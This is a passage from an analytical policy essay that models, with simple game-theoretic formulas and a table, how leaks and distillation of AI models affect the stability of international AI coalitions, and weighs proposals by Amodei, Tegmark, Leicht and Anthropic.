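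An AI coalition would face the same difficulty with any country that has something the others need. Shutting out a country with cheap electricity, good researchers or a chip industry would hurt the members, so that country could refuse the safety obligations and still expect an invitation. Shutting out a country with none of these would hurt them very little, but its membership would also add little. A public rule, or a treaty that requires a vote to make exceptions, would make the threat of exclusion somewhat more believable, but would also make it harder for the coalition to strike a deal with a latecomer it wanted.

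Buchner and colleagues also modelled a research agreement with no limits on emissions. It was profitable and stable once $\beta$ reached 0.2, but global emissions in 2050 were almost 50 per cent higher than if the EU, Japan and Russia had kept to their Kyoto limits. Emissions rose because the economies grew faster than they became cleaner. A coalition that shared models but dropped the safety obligations might also hold together easily and make the world less safe.

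### More members, more leaks

The calculations so far assume that the leak share does not depend on the coalition's size. But each new member brings more staff, offices and contractors, and perhaps its own copy of the weights. Fuchs and Khan got their secrets through a partner country. If each member independently has a chance $p$ of leaking a model while it is still valuable, the chance that at least one of $n$ members leaks it is $1-(1-p)^n$.

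This can limit the coalition's size by itself. Take the favourable case, in which outsiders are seven months behind and a model's value halves every four months, so that $\lambda$ is 0.30. Assume that a leak gives outsiders everything at once. A country that leaves, or stays out, while $m$ others remain as members then forgoes an expected benefit of

$$(1-\lambda)(1-p)^m g$$

and membership stops growing when this falls below 2.5. With $g$ at 4, the results are as follows.

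| Chance that a given member leaks | Chance of a leak among 4 members | Among 10 | Among 20 | Size at which the coalition stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20 |
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 18% | 12 |
| 2% | 8% | 18% | 33% | 6 |
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 64% | 4 |

A coalition that could include all twenty countries if nobody leaked stops growing at six members if each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking.

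The formula is pessimistic in some ways. Keeping the weights in one place would reduce $p$ a lot, if members agreed to do without their own copies. The coalition could also refuse to admit the least careful states. A state that might have stolen the weights has less reason to do so once it is a member. If China were the most likely thief, admitting it could reduce the chance of theft, though it would also give China the model. But members' risks are not independent, since one breach could expose everyone if they all used the same supplier.

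### What a copy does not include

Someone who obtains a copy of a model gets only that model, so members would still have some advantages. These are worth paying for only if outsiders can't get them elsewhere.

The simplest benefit of membership is getting the model earlier than outsiders. A leak ends the head start with that model, but members keep whatever they did with it beforehand. If they used those months to repair the software that runs their power grids, the repairs last. Outsiders also share some of the earlier benefit, since a flaw repaired in widely used software is repaired for every country that installs the update.

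Computing power is much harder to copy than a model, and serving a whole country takes thousands of chips. A coalition that pooled its chips could offer members more than a stolen model would. But outsiders can also buy or rent chips, using the money they saved by not joining. Compute attracts members only if the coalition can get it more cheaply than outsiders can or deny it to them. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a coalition of middle powers is more likely to be denied compute than to deny it to others.

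Models that the coalition has not released are safe from distillation, though not from theft. They are also of little use to most members, such as a ministry in Oslo, because only the coalition's own researchers can use them. They do give members the prospect of better models next year, when the coalition releases them. Outsiders will eventually match those too, so unreleased models lengthen the outsiders' lag but do not stop capability from leaking.

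Current services include running the model, updating it, fixing its faults, adapting it to a member's language and providing support when something breaks. A stolen copy comes with none of these, but other companies offer to run open-weight models for customers, and American developers sell their own services. A coalition can add a guarantee that nobody will cut off the service, as Washington did to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Leakage makes this guarantee less valuable, because a country that can fall back on a free model seven months behind the best one loses only the difference between the two when its supplier cuts it off.

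A say in decisions is the easiest benefit to restrict to members, since copying a leaked model doesn't give an outsider a vote. Members could decide which languages to train on, what to test for and when to pause. A leak weakens the vote somewhat, because members can no longer withhold a model that is already in circulation. Each new member also dilutes the others' votes, since one vote in twenty is much less likely to decide the outcome than one in four.

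If $k$ stands for the part of $g$ that a copy cannot supply, the condition for holding a large coalition becomes

$$k + (1-\lambda)(g-k) \ge 2.5$$

With $g$ at 4 and a leak share of 0.67, the coalition fails if all of the benefit comes from the model itself. It holds if $k$ is at least 1.75, or about 44 per cent of the total. Chips, reliable service and a vote would then have to be worth nearly as much to members as the model. That seems possible for a country like Sweden, which worries about losing access, but not for one that mainly wants the most capable model.

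### Capabilities that matter only to the first holder

If two countries are looking for the same flaw in a bank's software, one to exploit it and the other to repair it, whoever finds it second gets little or nothing. A patent race works the same way. An outsider's copy of a capability used in such races may be worthless even if it arrives only a month late. In that case the leak share is 0 however short the lag is, and a benefit of 2.5 is enough to keep all twenty countries in the example as members.

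That is a weaker basis for a coalition than it looks, because the members cannot all be first. If twenty governments receive a model for breaking into computer systems at the same time, none has an advantage over the others. They share an advantage over outsiders, which disappears once there are no outsiders left. The benefit $g$ therefore shrinks as the coalition grows, much as the firms' advantage does in Carraro and Siniscalco's model. Capabilities of this kind favour a small, closed club, which would do less for safety than a large one.

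A leak is also worse here, because members lose the benefit itself, as well as their advantage, if the thief uses the copy first. Normally they can still use their model after outsiders get a copy. Outsiders who expect to lose everything by being late have the strongest reason to steal the model, sabotage it or start a crash programme of their own. The penalty for being late therefore makes membership more attractive but also raises the chance $p$ that the model leaks.

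Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that AI as a whole could work like this. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. If the length of task that models can handle keeps doubling every four months, models with a three-year lead can handle tasks about 500 times as long, while those with a seven-month lead can handle tasks 3.4 times as long. Progress would have to be about five times as fast for a seven-month lead to matter as much as a three-year lead does now. That could happen if AI speeds up AI research, but a coalition that planned on it would be relying on the scenario with the least evidence.

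### Selective membership

*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to seek "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer the benefits of powerful AI to a widening group of countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology.

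Leakage undermines the reward for membership, because a country that needs an adequate model more than the best one can download a Chinese model without supporting anybody's strategy. Atoms for Peace is also an awkward precedent, because sharing the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology gave away part of the capability that the programme meant to keep in check. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States.

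Amodei's proposal of June 2026 relies more on hardware. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another and share economic benefits, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. Hardware is the right basis for exclusion, because a chip cannot be copied the way a file can. But he wants each country to keep "full authority over its own affairs", which makes other leaks hard to stop. The coalition would depend on each member to police its own resellers, contractors and laboratories, and would have no power to step in if a member did not.

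Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk, rejects the aim itself. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that if the United States races China to build human-level AI, the only winners will be machines. His argument depends on whether developers can control such systems, which Amodei also regards as uncertain. Leakage strengthens his argument in one respect, because a seven-month lead gives the leader little time to stop and make its systems safe. The coalition might therefore run the risks of a race without getting the safety margin meant to justify it.

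Anthropic says the democracies' lead over China depends on stopping leaks. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, policymakers tighten chip controls, disrupt distillation and speed up AI adoption in democracies, which then have a commanding lead. In the other, policymakers do not do this, and China is competitive near the frontier. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the favourable scenario means a lead of 12 to 24 months. If models lose half their value in a year, the leak share would be between 0.5 and 0.25, and a coalition whose benefit $g$ is 4 would hold only if the lead exceeded 17 months. Even the favourable scenario may therefore not be enough to hold the coalition together. Anthropic would gain commercially from the measures it recommends.

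Besides his plan for an independent project, Leicht has proposed a more modest exchange. His *Forging a Pax Silica*, which takes up the American-led coalition for securing the AI supply chain, suggests that American allies supply what they already make well. Germany, for instance, would use American AI to make industrial components in exchange for access to frontier capabilities. This partly solves the credibility problem, because the United States needs the components and so has a reason to keep its side of the bargain. But Germany would have to adapt its factories first, and could not easily adapt them back if Washington later restricted access, which the June order showed it can do within days. If open-weight models stay close behind, Germany would also gain only a small advantage from the exchange. *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, warns that the coalition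 could damage confidence in American leadership if its signature projects never get built.

### Open membership

If outsiders will get most of the capability anyway, a coalition that keeps them out gets little for what it spends on secrecy. It might do better to admit every country that accepts its safety rules. Countries that would have gained the capability anyway would then at least be bound by those rules. They would have less reason to steal, more countries would share the cost, and those left out would find it harder to form a coalition of their own. Carraro and Siniscalco find that if countries outside one agreement can sign another, several rival coalitions usually form. With fifteen identical countries, one possible outcome is a group of nine and a group of six. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues for a similar policy on the grounds that the technology's danger makes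 competition between great powers suicidally reckless.

The main difficulty is that leakage weakens the reasons for accepting obligations as well as the case for secrecy. An outsider that already gets two thirds of the benefit will not accept burdensome rules to get the remaining third. In El-Sayed and Rubio's model, the agreement that everybody joined required very little of its members.

But a coalition can adjust what it asks for. Suppose that each country in the example makes only a fraction $x$ of the full contribution, which costs it $3.5x$ and gives every country $x$. A member that leaves now saves $2.5x$, so all twenty stay if

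$$x \le \frac{(1-\lambda)\,g}{2.5}$$

With $g$ at 4 and a leak share of 0.67, $x$ can be as high as 0.53. If twenty countries each do about half as much, their total gain is 175, compared with 66 when four countries do everything. A leak that would break up a coalition with demanding terms can therefore still allow a large coalition with easier ones.

This assumes that half the effort brings half the benefit, which may be roughly true of cutting emissions but is less plausible for testing AI models. If a dangerous ability shows up only in the most expensive tests, twenty countries that each run only the cheap ones will all miss it.
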